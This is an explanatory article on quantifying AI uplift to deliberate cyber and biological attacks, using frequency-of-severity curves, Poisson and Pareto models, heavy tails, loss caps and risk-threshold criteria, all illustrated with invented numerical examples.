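# Modeling AI uplift as a change in attack frequency or attack severity

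## The frequency-of-severity curve and where AI can change it

AI uplift is the change in the risk of deliberate attacks that results from attackers' access to artificial intelligence. Researchers use the term mostly for cyberattacks and biological weapons. They measure uplift against a baseline, the estimated risk with no AI help or with a stated level of it. Attackers who use AI may try more often, succeed in a larger share of attempts, or do more harm when they succeed. More attempts or a higher success rate raises the attack frequency, the expected number of successful attacks a year. More harm per success raises the severity, the damage from one successful attack in money or deaths.

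Anyone estimating the risk of AI-assisted attacks has to decide whether AI changes their frequency or their severity. That choice can change the probability of a catastrophe many times over without changing the average yearly loss. The methods for analyzing this effect come from nuclear engineering and insurance, and are decades older than current AI systems.

### From three questions to a curve

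Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it happens. Answering all three gives a triplet of scenario, likelihood and damage, and they defined risk as the whole set of triplets. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies this scheme to AI, where the scenarios are events that AI causes or makes worse.

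A long list of triplets is hard to read, so Kaplan and Garrick turned it into a curve. Suppose an analyst expects 1.5 attacks a year that cost $1 million each, 0.4 that cost $5 million, and 0.1 that cost $25 million. Adding these frequencies from the most costly group down gives 0.1 attacks a year of $25 million or more, 0.5 of $5 million or more, and 2 of $1 million or more. These totals form a staircase when plotted against the size of the loss. Real attacks within each group differ a little in cost, so the analyst smooths the staircase into a curve. This frequency-of-severity curve shows, for each level of harm, the expected number of attacks a year that do at least that much harm. The best-known early examples are in the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government report that plotted the frequency of air crashes, dam failures and other accidents against the number of people killed.

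Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common phrase "risk is probability times consequence" because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as the same thing. Two $3 million attacks a year and one $300 million attack every 50 years both cost an average of $6 million a year. A company can pay for the $3 million attacks out of each year's revenue, but the $300 million attack might bankrupt it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), points out that for the same expected loss, an insurer must hold much more capital when losses are more variable. With a heavy enough tail, a single claim can exceed all the others combined, and selling more policies no longer spreads the risk.

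If the curve with AI help lies above the baseline at every level of harm, the risk has increased by any reasonable measure. But the two curves can also cross. If the curve with AI help is higher for large losses and lower for small ones, whether the risk has increased depends on how much weight the analyst gives to large losses. Kaplan and Garrick accepted that such weights can be used to reduce each curve to a single number, but warned that this loses most of the information.

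### How many attacks succeed

The running example begins with 200 attempts a year, where an attempt is one try at an attack, successful or not. Each has a 1% success rate, which is the probability that it causes the harm the analyst is counting. Attack frequency, written λ, is the product of the two:

λ = attempts a year × success rate = 200 × 0.01 = 2 successful attacks a year.

Two is an average, and actual years will differ from it. If attacks arrive independently of one another and at a steady average rate, the number in any one year follows a Poisson distribution, which needs only that average:

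P(exactly n successful attacks in a year) = e^-λ × λ^n / n!

With λ = 2, about 14% of years have no successful attack, 27% have one, another 27% have two, and 5% have five or more. Reactor analysts use the same model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training slides, *Uncertainty*, treat the events that start an accident as a Poisson process and compare them to radioactive decay.

Attackers share tools and copy methods that work, so real attacks tend to cluster more than a Poisson model allows. The model is still a sensible place to start, partly because it is easy to break into parts. If attempts follow a Poisson distribution and each succeeds independently with the same probability, then successes also follow a Poisson distribution, as do successes above any chosen size.

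### How much harm each one does

In many kinds of loss data, most events are small and a few are enormous. The Pareto distribution describes that pattern with two numbers. One is the smallest loss that counts, m. The other is the tail exponent, a, which sets how quickly larger losses become rarer. For any loss x above the minimum,

P(severity > x) = (x/m)^-a

When a is smaller, the tail is heavier and a larger share of attacks are very large. Some papers instead report the exponent of the probability density, which is a + 1, so readers have to check which exponent a paper uses.

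The example uses a minimum loss of $1 million and a tail exponent of 1.5. Each doubling of the loss then cuts the share of attacks that reach it to about 35% of what it was. Half of all successful attacks cost less than $1.6 million, but the mean is well above that:

mean severity = m × a/(a − 1) = $1 million × 1.5/0.5 = $3 million.

Expected annual loss is attack frequency times mean severity, or 2 × $3 million = $6 million. The formula for the mean works only when a is greater than 1, because at 1 or below the tail is so heavy that the mean is infinite. In the example, a is between 1 and 2, so the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, and a new record loss can make the average of observed losses jump.

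Multiplying the attack frequency by the Pareto formula gives the frequency-of-severity curve for the example. A loss of $100 million is 100 times the minimum, and 100^1.5 is 1,000, so one successful attack in 1,000 causes a loss at least that large. With 2 successful attacks a year, the expected number of such losses is 0.002 a year.

| Loss of at least | Attacks a year | Average wait | Share of expected annual loss |
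|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2 | 6 months | 100% |
| $10 million | 0.063 | 16 years | 32% |
| $100 million | 0.002 | 500 years | 10% |
| $1 billion | 0.000063 | 16,000 years | 3% |

These numbers are invented for illustration, but the pattern is typical of heavy tails. A tenth of the expected loss comes from attacks that happen once in 500 years, and a decade of records would almost certainly include none of them.

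With logarithmic scales on both axes, the Pareto curve is a straight line that never ends. This is the model's least believable feature, because an attack can't destroy more than exists. The reactor curves that Kaplan and Garrick reproduced bend downward toward a maximum possible damage. An analyst who cares about the far end of the tail has to decide where, if anywhere, the line should bend.

### Chance and ignorance

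Even if an analyst knew that the true values were 200 attempts, a 1% success rate and a Pareto parameter of 1.5, next year's losses would still be unpredictable. The year might bring no successful attacks or five, and one of them might be huge. This is aleatory uncertainty, the chance variation that remains when the parameters are known. In practice nobody knows the parameters. The success rate might be 0.5% or 3%, and the Pareto distribution might be the wrong model. That lack of knowledge is epistemic uncertainty. In its guidance on reactor risk assessments, the NRC divides it into uncertainty about parameters, about the model, and about completeness, meaning whether the analyst has left something out.

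Modelers partly choose where to draw the line between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds that what looks like chance at one level of detail can become missing knowledge at a finer one. In the running example, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, but someone who had inspected every target's defenses could predict many of the results.

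To separate chance from ignorance, Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency from probability. A frequency is the result of repeating something many times, even if only in imagination, while a probability is a degree of belief. If the same year could be repeated many times, the records would give one frequency-of-severity curve. Since it can't, the analyst draws a family of candidate curves and attaches a probability to each. If the 90th-percentile curve shows 0.01 attacks a year at $100 million, the analyst is 90% confident that the true frequency at that severity is no higher. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, considered this "probability of frequency" format the most general and useful way to express likelihood. The format also makes the choice of which quantile to act on an explicit policy decision. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that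 a cautious regulator can act on an upper quantile of the estimated harm, and one who worries about needless rules can act on a lower quantile.

Mixing up the two kinds of uncertainty can hide the tail. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that SaferAI, an AI risk organization, developed for estimating harm from AI misuse. Experts give a range for each parameter, and a computer draws values from those ranges thousands of times. For each draw, it calculates an average annual harm without simulating how harm varies from year to year, so the spread of results reflects only the experts' uncertainty about the parameters. If every parameter in the running example were known, the method would return $6 million on every draw, and the $100 million attack would never appear. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate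 total risk when losses have fat tails, and they recommend modeling tail risks separately.

### Five places where AI can enter

The number of attempts is itself a product, of the number of actors and the attempts each one makes. Writing it that way puts everything AI might change into one formula:

attacks a year above x = actors × attempts per actor × success rate × (x/m)^-a

| Quantity | Baseline in the example | How AI might change it |
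|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 20 | People who lacked the skill or the incentive begin to try |
| Attempts per actor | 10 a year | Automation makes each attempt faster or cheaper |
| Success rate | 1% | Help at the steps where attempts usually fail |
| Severity scale (m) | $1 million | Every attack does more harm by the same factor |
| Severity shape (a) | 1.5 | The exponent falls, and the largest attacks gain most |

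The split into 20 actors and 10 attempts each is arbitrary, since any pair that multiplies to 200 gives the same curve. Murray and colleagues separate the two because AI could affect them for different reasons. The prospect of better returns could draw in new attackers, while faster tools could let existing ones make more attempts. They define frequency as the number of attempts, including those that fail. The distinction between actors and attempts may not last, because *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) warns that with fully autonomous attacks, one actor could launch orders of magnitude more attempts than human attackers can manage. The number of attempts would then depend more on what the AI can do than on how many people want to attack.

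*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a companion report on cyberattacks, names two of these changes and gives a formula for each. Volume uplift is the number of actors times attempts per actor with AI, divided by the same product at baseline. Efficacy uplift is the success rate with AI divided by the baseline success rate. At baseline, attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the easiest task in the tests the report uses. If AI raised the figures in the example to 30 actors, 12 attempts each and a 1.5% success rate, volume uplift would be 360/200, or 1.8, and efficacy uplift would be 1.5. The attack frequency would rise from 2 to 5.4 a year.

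The success rate also needs careful interpretation, because the attempts that AI adds may not resemble the existing ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies its success rates with AI only to the added attempts. If AI brought 100 unskilled newcomers into the example, each making one attempt with a 0.5% chance of success, the overall success rate would fall from 1% to 0.83%, while the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 2 to 2.5.

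Severity is harder to quantify. The cyberattack report also discusses target uplift, in which AI lets attackers go after larger, richer and perhaps better-defended victims. It gives no simple equation for this, and there may not be one. Moving to bigger victims could raise the harm from each success while lowering the success rate. Both SaferAI papers represent harm with one quantity, the damage per successful attack, so their models have no separate parameter for a fall in the tail exponent. Yet frequency and tail can move in opposite directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports signs of this for AI agents, with fewer incidents per unit of use but larger worst losses, although it is more about mishaps and liability than deliberate attack.

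### What counts as an event

All of these labels depend on what the analyst decides to count. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes that the chance of one particular interaction with an AI system causing harm may be tiny, while the chance that some interaction causes harm during the year is much higher. In the running example, a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, and a year has an 86% chance of at least one success. If the analyst counts only losses of $100 million or more, the figures drop to one in 100,000 for an attempt and 0.2% for a year, even though the attackers and their methods are the same.

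Recording only losses above a threshold can also make an increase in severity look like a pure increase in frequency. Suppose AI doubles the harm from every attack, raising the smallest loss to $2 million, while attackers still succeed twice a year. Losses of $100 million or more would then occur 0.0057 times a year instead of 0.002. An analyst who records only those losses would see their frequency nearly triple but their average size stay the same, because under a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5, the average loss above any threshold is three times that threshold.

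Deaths work the same way. A forecaster might define the event as a deliberately caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. If AI help raises an epidemic's death toll from 60,000 to 120,000, the count goes up by one, and greater severity appears in the model as greater frequency. The success rate also rises, because under this definition an attempt that kills 60,000 people is a failure.

Grouping attacks raises a similar difficulty. If attackers break into one software supplier and through it reach 40 companies, each of which loses $3 million, the analyst can record one attack of $120 million or 40 attacks of $3 million. The expected annual loss is the same either way, but only the first count raises the curve at $100 million. Counting 40 attacks also breaks the assumption that attacks arrive independently.

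Kaplan and Garrick required only that the categories not overlap, so that no event is counted twice, but even this may be hard to achieve for AI. *Dark Speculation* (2025) accepts that standard models can describe how often harmful events occur and how bad they are, but argues that frontier AI presents an earlier problem, because analysts cannot yet imagine all the events that belong on the list. Critics of reactor studies had raised a similar objection, and Kaplan and Garrick answered it by adding a category, "other", for every scenario nobody had thought of. They estimated its frequency from the fact that no such scenario had happened so far. That record was reasonable evidence for reactors, because future plants would run much as past ones had. It is weaker evidence for AI-assisted attacks, because most of the uneventful years came before attackers had capable AI.

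## Theory: what more attempts, more successes and a heavier tail do to the curve

In the running example, attackers make 200 attempts a year, 1% of them succeed, and the expected annual loss is $6 million. Suppose AI triples that loss to $18 million. Attackers might try three times as often, succeed three times as often, or do three times as much harm in every attack. Or the tail might become heavier, with most attacks staying about the same size while the largest become far larger. These changes are all the same uplift when measured by expected annual loss, but attacks costing more than $10 billion would be ten times as frequent with the heavier tail as with the extra attempts.

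### More attempts and more successes

If attackers make 600 attempts a year and still succeed 1% of the time, the attack frequency rises to 600 × 0.01 = 6. Each success does as much harm as before, so mean severity stays at $3 million and the expected annual loss is 6 × $3 million = $18 million. The new curve is

attacks a year above x = 6 × (x/$1 million)^-1.5

This is three times the baseline at every level of loss. Attacks of $100 million or more go from 0.002 a year to 0.006, or from one every 500 years to one every 167. On logarithmic axes, the line moves up and stays parallel to the old one.

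Raising the success rate to 3% with 200 attempts a year has the same effect on the curve as making 600 attempts at 1%, because both give an average of 6 successes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* treats the two changes separately, as efficacy uplift and volume uplift, but a record of losses can't be used to tell them apart. A count of failed attempts can, since an average of 194 fail each year in the first case and 594 in the second. The match is exact only if the number of attempts follows a Poisson distribution, but the exception hardly matters. If the number were the same every year, the chance of a year with no success would be 0.23% with 200 attempts and 0.24% with 600.

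The number of attempts has no fixed ceiling, but the success rate can't exceed 100%, so its largest possible uplift is one divided by the baseline rate. A better success rate alone can therefore multiply expected annual loss by at most 100 if attackers start at a 1% success rate, and by at most 2.5 if they start at 40%.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports a test that gives a sense of how close this ceiling might be, in which AI agents attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. No model released before 2026 completed all the steps. Of two models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed them in 2 of 10 runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. If these were success rates against real victims, 20% would leave room for a fivefold improvement and 60% for less than a twofold one. The paper acknowledges that they are not, and ten runs is a small sample. The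 confidence interval for 2 successes in 10 runs is about 3% to 56%, so the room for improvement could be anywhere from less than twofold to about thirtyfold. Measured against the older models' baseline of zero, any success is an infinite relative uplift, so only the absolute change is meaningful.

The ceiling applies to each step of an attack as well as to the whole. If an attack succeeds only when every step does, its success rate is the product of the steps' success rates, each measured given that the earlier steps worked. Five steps at 40% each give 0.4^5, or about 1%. AI that made one of those steps certain would raise the overall rate 2.5-fold, and an uplift of nearly 100-fold would require certainty at all five. Modest gains at every step multiply, so raising each from 40% to 50% would roughly triple the overall rate (1.25^5 ≈ 3.05). AI could also open a second route through a step.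 Two independent routes that each work 40% of the time give that step a success rate of 1 − 0.6^2 = 64%, which multiplies the overall rate by 1.6.

### More harm in every attack, or mostly in the largest

In a scale change, every attack becomes more harmful by the same factor. If that factor is 3, the smallest loss rises from $1 million to $3 million and the mean from $3 million to $9 million. Attackers still succeed twice a year, so the expected annual loss is again $18 million. For losses of $3 million or more, the curve is

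attacks a year above x = 2 × (x/$3 million)^-1.5 = 10.4 × (x/$1 million)^-1.5

Tripling the harm from each attack makes large losses 5.2 times as frequent. An attack that would have cost $33 million now costs $100 million, and attacks costing at least $33 million were 5.2 times as common as those costing at least $100 million. Tripling the number of attacks would raise the expected annual loss by the same amount but add less to the tail.

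In a shape change the smallest loss stays at $1 million and the tail exponent falls. (How AI might cause that is a separate question.) To triple the expected annual loss with two attacks a year, mean severity has to reach $9 million:

a/(a − 1) = 9, so a = 9/8 = 1.125

attacks a year above x = 2 × (x/$1 million)^-1.125

On logarithmic axes, this line starts at the same point as the baseline and falls less steeply, so the gap between them widens as losses grow. Attacks are 2.4 times as frequent as in the baseline at $10 million, 5.6 times at $100 million and 32 times at $10 billion.

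| Change | Successful attacks a year | Mean severity | Over $10 million, a year | Over $100 million, a year | Over $10 billion, a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | $3 million | 0.063 | 0.002 | 0.000002 |
| 600 attempts | 6 | $3 million | 0.19 | 0.006 | 0.000006 |
| 3% success rate | 6 | $3 million | 0.19 | 0.006 | 0.000006 |
| Threefold scale | 2 | $9 million | 0.33 | 0.0104 | 0.0000104 |
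| Tail exponent 1.125 | 2 | $9 million | 0.15 | 0.0112 | 0.000063 |

The heavier tail looks worst at $10 billion but mildest of all at $10 million. To find where its curve crosses the one for 600 attempts, set the two equal, with x in millions of dollars:

2 × x^-1.125 = 6 × x^-1.5, so x^0.375 = 3 and x = 3^(8/3) = 18.7

Losses below about $19 million are less frequent with the heavier tail than with the extra attempts, and losses above that are more frequent. Where the two curves cross, both give an attack of $19 million or more about once every 13 years. The heavier-tail curve crosses the threefold-scale curve at $81 million. In a typical decade, a heavier tail would probably seem less serious than more attempts, because attackers would still succeed about twice a year and the median loss would rise only from $1.6 million to $1.9 million. Yet attacks above $19 million would account for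 69% of the expected annual loss, compared with 23% with more attempts.

### Why more attacks and bigger attacks look alike in the tail

The threefold scale change had the same effect on large losses as a 5.2-fold increase in attempts would have had. With a Pareto tail, there is always such a match. Multiplying the attack frequency λ by k turns the curve into

k × λ × (x/m)^-a

Multiplying the smallest loss m by c instead gives

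λ × (x/(c × m))^-a = c^a × λ × (x/m)^-a

These are equal for every loss above c × m if c^a = k, or c = k^(1/a). With an exponent of 1.5, tripling the number of attacks has the same effect on the tail as making each attack 3^(1/1.5) = 2.08 times as harmful. Nobody could tell which of the two had happened from a record of losses above $2.08 million, however long and accurate it was.

In a power law, doubling the size of an event divides its frequency by the same number, whatever the starting size. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) call this property scale invariance in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*. Because of it, moving the straight line on a log-log plot to the right gives the same line as moving it up.

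Inflation has the same effect on insurance claims. Raschke (2019), in *Alternative modelling and inference methods for claim size distributions*, gives a hypothetical example in which claims rise by 5% a year for ten years and the tail exponent is 1. Among claims above a fixed threshold, the distribution of sizes stays the same while the number of claims grows by 5% a year. With an exponent of 1.5, the number would grow by 7.6% a year. Raschke concludes that analysts can estimate the tail exponent, but not the frequency, from old claims without adjusting them for inflation. An increase in the harm from every cyberattack would work like inflation. Under the contracts that *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes, a reinsurer pays only for claims above an agreed amount, so it sees only the large losses.

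Small losses can distinguish more frequent successful attacks from more harmful ones. If attackers succeed six times a year instead of two, an average of four of those attacks cost between $1 million and $2.08 million each. If attackers still succeed twice a year but each attack is 2.08 times as harmful, no attack costs less than $2.08 million. The four smaller attacks in the first case cost a total of $5.5 million a year, which is the whole difference between its expected annual loss of $18 million and the second case's $12.5 million.

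Using small losses this way requires a model that fits them, and the Pareto distribution often doesn't. In the terrorism records that Clauset and colleagues studied, the power law begins at 12 deaths, and only 547 of the 9,101 deadly attacks killed at least that many people. Separating frequency from scale in those records would require a second model for the other 94%.

### Infinite means and upper limits

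The mean becomes infinite when the exponent falls to 1, so small changes around 1.125 greatly change the expected loss. A further fall to 1.01 would raise the expected annual loss from $18 million to $202 million, while the expected number of attacks causing losses of $100 million or more would rise only from 0.011 to 0.019 a year.

At an exponent of exactly 1, each doubling of the loss halves the frequency. Attacks costing $1 million to $2 million then add as much to the expected annual loss as attacks costing $2 million to $4 million, or $4 million to $8 million, so the expected loss is infinite if losses have no upper limit. The St. Petersburg paradox has the same structure. A lottery pays 2^n dollars with probability 2^-n, so each possible prize adds $1 and the expected payout is infinite, although few people would pay even $20 to play. With an exponent below 1, each range adds more than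 the one before it.

Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, point out that ordinary quantities can have an infinite mean, such as $1 million divided by a random number between 0 and 1. They also list published estimates of the tail exponent that fall below 1 for several kinds of real loss, including the costs of cyber incidents, nuclear accidents and wildfires. At such exponents, the average of past losses tends to rise without limit as the record gets longer.

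An infinite mean also makes expected annual loss useless as a measure of uplift. Tripling the attempts would make attacks of every size three times as frequent, but the expected loss would still be infinite. *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty* (2009) notes that any positive probability of an exponent of 1 or less, however small, makes the predicted mean loss infinite.

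Real harm has an upper limit, so its mean is finite. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) uses the world's population as the limit on deaths from an epidemic, and a company can't lose more than it is worth. But past losses are little help in estimating the limit. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) shows that when the limit is far above the largest loss on record, curves with and without it are almost identical over the range of the data.

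The simplest way to add a limit H is to count every loss that would have exceeded it as exactly H. Mean severity for any exponent other than 1 is then

mean severity = m × (a − (H/m)^(1 − a))/(a − 1)

For the running example, this formula gives these expected annual losses. The last row uses an exponent of 0.7, for which the mean is finite only if losses have an upper limit.

| Change | Limit of $1 billion | Limit of $1 trillion | No limit |
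|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $5.9 million | $6.0 million | $6 million |
| 600 attempts or 3% success rate | $17.6 million | $18.0 million | $18 million |
| Threefold scale | $17.3 million | $18.0 million | $18 million |
| Tail exponent 1.125 | $11.3 million | $15.2 million | $18 million |
| Tail exponent 0.7 | $48 million | $416 million | Infinite |

The limit barely matters for the changes that keep the exponent at 1.5. It matters a great deal with an exponent of 1.125, because almost a fifth of the uncapped expected loss comes from attacks that cost more than $1 trillion. With a limit of $1 billion, the heavier tail roughly doubles the baseline loss instead of tripling it. At an exponent of 0.7, the expected loss depends mostly on the limit the analyst picks. Chen and Wang warn that capping an infinite-mean model can give varying or even misleading results for this reason.

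The results also depend on how the analyst imposes the limit. Counting larger losses as exactly $1 billion puts 0.00084 attacks a year at the limit when the exponent is 1.125. Truncating the distribution, which rules out larger losses and spreads their probability over the smaller ones, puts none there. Taleb and Cirillo object to truncation's abrupt cutoff and prefer to compress losses smoothly as they approach the limit. With a limit of $1 billion, their formula reduces a $100 million loss to $95 million, a $1 billion loss to $632 million, and a $5 billion loss to $993 million. Truncation gives a higher mean than this smooth version, particularly when the exponent is below 1. An analyst who wants the frequency of catastrophes should choose a threshold well below the limit, where the three methods nearly agree.

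A limit may also hold only some of the time. Raschke models insurers that usually review very large claims more strictly. The resulting curve drops over the range where the review takes effect and then continues parallel to the original line. If defenders contained 90% of the attacks that grew past $100 million, the far tail would fall to a tenth of its former height, with the same exponent. An AI-assisted attacker who cut the containment rate from 90% to 70% would triple the frequency of the very largest losses and change nothing below $100 million.

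AI could also raise the limit, by letting one attack reach victims that no single attack could before. If the baseline limit moved from $1 billion to $10 billion, the expected annual loss would rise only from $5.87 million to $5.96 million. But attacks costing more than $1 billion, which were impossible under the old limit, would occur at a rate of 0.000063 a year, and no past loss would have shown that they could happen.

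### From frequency to the chance of at least one attack

People who make policy often want a probability instead of a frequency, such as the chance of at least one $100 million attack in the next ten years. If attacks arrive independently at a steady rate, and F is the expected number a year above the chosen loss, the chance of at least one in t years is

P = 1 − e^(-F × t)

*Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an insurance textbook, emphasizes that a frequency means little without a unit of exposure. The unit here is a year, but it could also be a company or a computer. Over ten years, the baseline gives a 2.0% chance of at least one attack costing $100 million or more. That chance rises to 5.8% with 600 attempts, 9.9% with the threefold scale change, and 10.6% with the heavier tail.

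For rare attacks, the probability is almost proportional to the frequency, so tripling the frequency nearly triples the probability. This isn't true of common attacks. Tripling attempts to 600 raises the yearly chance of at least one successful attack of any size from 86% to 99.8%, a relative increase of only about 15%. A ratio of probabilities can therefore make a threefold uplift look small if the event was already likely. Converting the probabilities back to frequencies with F = −ln(1 − P)/t avoids this problem. For example, a forecaster who raises the yearly chance from 50% to 75% has doubled the expected number of attacks per year, from 0.69 to 1.39.

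At a given attack frequency, clustering lowers the chance of at least one attack in a year. If $100 million attacks always came in pairs, a frequency of 0.002 a year would mean one pair every 1,000 years on average, and the yearly chance of at least one attack would be about 0.1% instead of 0.2%.

### Why two criteria can rank the same uplifts differently

None of the changes so far makes attacks less frequent at any level of loss, so all of them are clearly worse than the baseline. (For single losses, Chen and Wang call this relation stochastic order.) Two criteria can rank a pair of uplifts differently only if the uplifts' curves cross.

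One new uplift of that kind raises attackers' attempts from 200 to 800 a year, while another leaves them at 200 but lowers the tail exponent to 1.2.

| Measure | 800 attempts | Tail exponent 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $24 million | $12 million |
| Over $10 million, a year | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Over $100 million, a year | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Over $10 billion, a year | 0.000008 | 0.000032 |

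Expected annual loss is twice as high with the extra attempts as with the heavier tail, but $10 billion attacks are four times as frequent with the heavier tail. A regulator who set the catastrophe threshold at $100 million would rate the two changes as equally bad.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a limit on acceptable risk can be a single pair of likelihood and severity, such as an expected value, or several pairs. Regulators who set limits on deaths usually use several pairs and often draw them as an FN line, which gives the highest acceptable frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. Some limits concern only the worst outcomes. For example, US aviation rules require that failures serious enough to prevent a safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

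*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* shows how much the two approaches can differ for AI. It estimates that public access to a model with Mythos Preview's abilities would add $67.9 billion a year to expected harm from cyberattacks. It compares this with California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, under which one test for a catastrophic risk is more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The estimate is 68 times the legal figure, but 73% of it comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, and according to the paper these attacks never come close to $1 billion each. The paper's model lets AI increase the number of attempts and their success rate, but keeps harm per success fixed. In this model, an AI system could far exceed an annual limit of $1 billion without making any billion-dollar attack more likely.

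Criteria based on catastrophes also have flaws, because they ignore everything below the threshold and can be inconsistent. Evans and Verlander (1997) objected to FN lines on both grounds in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*. Evans and Høj (2023) give a worked example in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*. One system has 0.1 accidents a year that kill 10 people each, and another has 0.01 accidents a year that kill 100 each. Both average one death a year, and both sit exactly on an FN line that allows 1/N accidents a year. The combined system should sit exactly on a line that allows twice as many. But it reaches only 55% of that limit, even though neither system has changed, because each reaches its own limit at a different number of deaths.

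Evans and Verlander preferred to minimize expected disutility, an average in which each accident is weighted by how bad it is judged to be. This approach is consistent and lets large losses count for more than their dollar value. With heavy tails, however, a small difference in the weights can change the result. Suppose disutility is proportional to the loss raised to a power w. At w = 1, expected disutility is proportional to the ordinary expected loss, and 800 attempts is the worse uplift. At w = 1.125, a $100 million loss counts as much as 178 losses of $1 million, rather than 100, and the two uplifts are equally bad. At w = 1.2, the heavier tail is infinitely worse unless harm has an upper limit. Two analysts who both weight catastrophes slightly above their dollar value could therefore easily disagree about which uplift to prevent first.

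### What one point on the curve leaves open

Suppose we have reliable evidence that AI has tripled the frequency of attacks costing $100 million or more, from 0.002 to 0.006 a year. Each of the following changes would produce this increase on its own.

| Explanation | Successful attacks a year | Expected annual loss | Over $10 billion, a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 attempts | 6 | $18 million | 0.000006 |
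| 3% success rate | 6 | $18 million | 0.000006 |
| Every attack 2.08 times as harmful | 2 | $12.5 million | 0.000006 |
| Tail exponent 1.26 | 2 | $9.6 million | 0.000018 |

All four explanations fit the evidence exactly. They differ by nearly a factor of two in expected annual loss and by a factor of three in the number of $10 billion attacks, and the explanation with the lowest expected loss has the most $10 billion attacks. Mixtures would fit as well. For example, doubling attempts and raising the success rate 1.5-fold also gives 0.006.

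The algebra shows why. Write N for attempts and p for the success rate, and mark the values with AI by a prime. For losses above both minimums, the uplift at loss x is

frequency with AI / baseline frequency = (N′/N) × (p′/p) × (m′/m)^a′ × (x/m)^(a − a′)

One point gives one equation with four unknowns on the right-hand side. An analyst who knows that the left-hand side is 3 can match that value by changing any of the four.

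Only the last factor depends on x, so a second point on the curve would show whether the exponent had changed. If attacks of $10 billion had also tripled in frequency, the exponent would be the same. If they had become nine times as frequent, it would have fallen to 1.26. The analyst could not separate the other three factors using large losses alone, however many there were. That would also require counting small successful attacks, to separate scale from frequency, and failed attacks, to separate attempts from success rate.

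Nobody can measure the frequency of an attack that happens once in 500,000 years, so the second point has to come from smaller losses. At $10 million, tripled attempts would give 0.19 attacks a year, or about two a decade, and an exponent of 1.26 would give 0.11, or about one a decade.

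## Theory: why one kind of uplift can turn into another

The calculations so far changed one quantity and held the rest fixed, but real changes seldom affect only one. Help with each step of an attack raises the success rate and can also make the severity tail heavier. Cheaper attempts can lower the average harm per attack while raising the total. Attackers and defenders also react to each other, so an increase in the success rate may partly turn into a change in the number of attempts.

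### Attacks with many steps

Suppose each step of an attack works half the time, and AI raises that to 70%, a 1.4-fold gain per step. A three-step attack then succeeds 34% of the time instead of 12.5%, or 2.7 times as often. A ten-step attack succeeds 2.8% of the time instead of 0.1%, or 29 times as often.

If more harmful attacks take more steps, the tail becomes heavier. Take an attacker in the running example who has already done $1 million of damage and tries for more. Each further step multiplies the damage by 1.59 and works half the time, and the first failure ends the attack with the damage done so far. Three further steps bring the damage to $4 million, and one attack in eight gets that far. Ten steps bring it to $102 million, and one attack in 1,024 gets that far. Both points lie on the example's original curve, with its tail exponent of 1.5. In general, if each step succeeds with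 probability q and multiplies the damage by b,

a = ln(1/q) / ln(b)

With q at 70%, the exponent falls to 0.77. Attacks that do at least $1 million of damage still happen twice a year, but those that do at least $102 million go from one every 512 years to one every 18, and the expected loss is infinite unless harm has an upper limit. Raising q from 50% to just 59% would lower the exponent to 1.125, the value that tripled the expected annual loss earlier. An analyst who modeled the same AI help as a higher success rate, with severity fixed, would multiply the frequency of attacks of every size by the same number and miss the change in the shape of the severity distribution.

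The assumption that harm grows with the number of steps is plausible when an intruder works through a company's network machine by machine. It fits less well when damage spreads without further effort by the attacker, as when an attack spreads from one compromised software supplier to all its customers.

The calculation also assumes that steps succeed or fail independently. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the same assumption about AI models carrying out long tasks. With no chance to correct mistakes, a model that gets 90% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 7 steps in a row, and one that gets 99% right has the same chance of completing 69. Measured success rates fall more slowly than this as tasks get longer. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, gave 19 models ordinary software tasks, singly and in chains of up to 20. The models' success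 rate on the 20-task chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of their success rates on the single tasks. Part of that gap may come from the test's design, because only some tasks in a chain depended on earlier ones.

Dependence between steps weakens the compounding. In the extreme case, each attacker can do either every step or none. If half of attackers can do every step, a ten-step attack succeeds as often as a three-step one, and raising that share to 70% makes both succeed 1.4 times as often. With the same average improvement per step, the uplift for a ten-step attack could therefore be anywhere from 1.4 times, if the steps are fully dependent, to 29 times, if they are independent.

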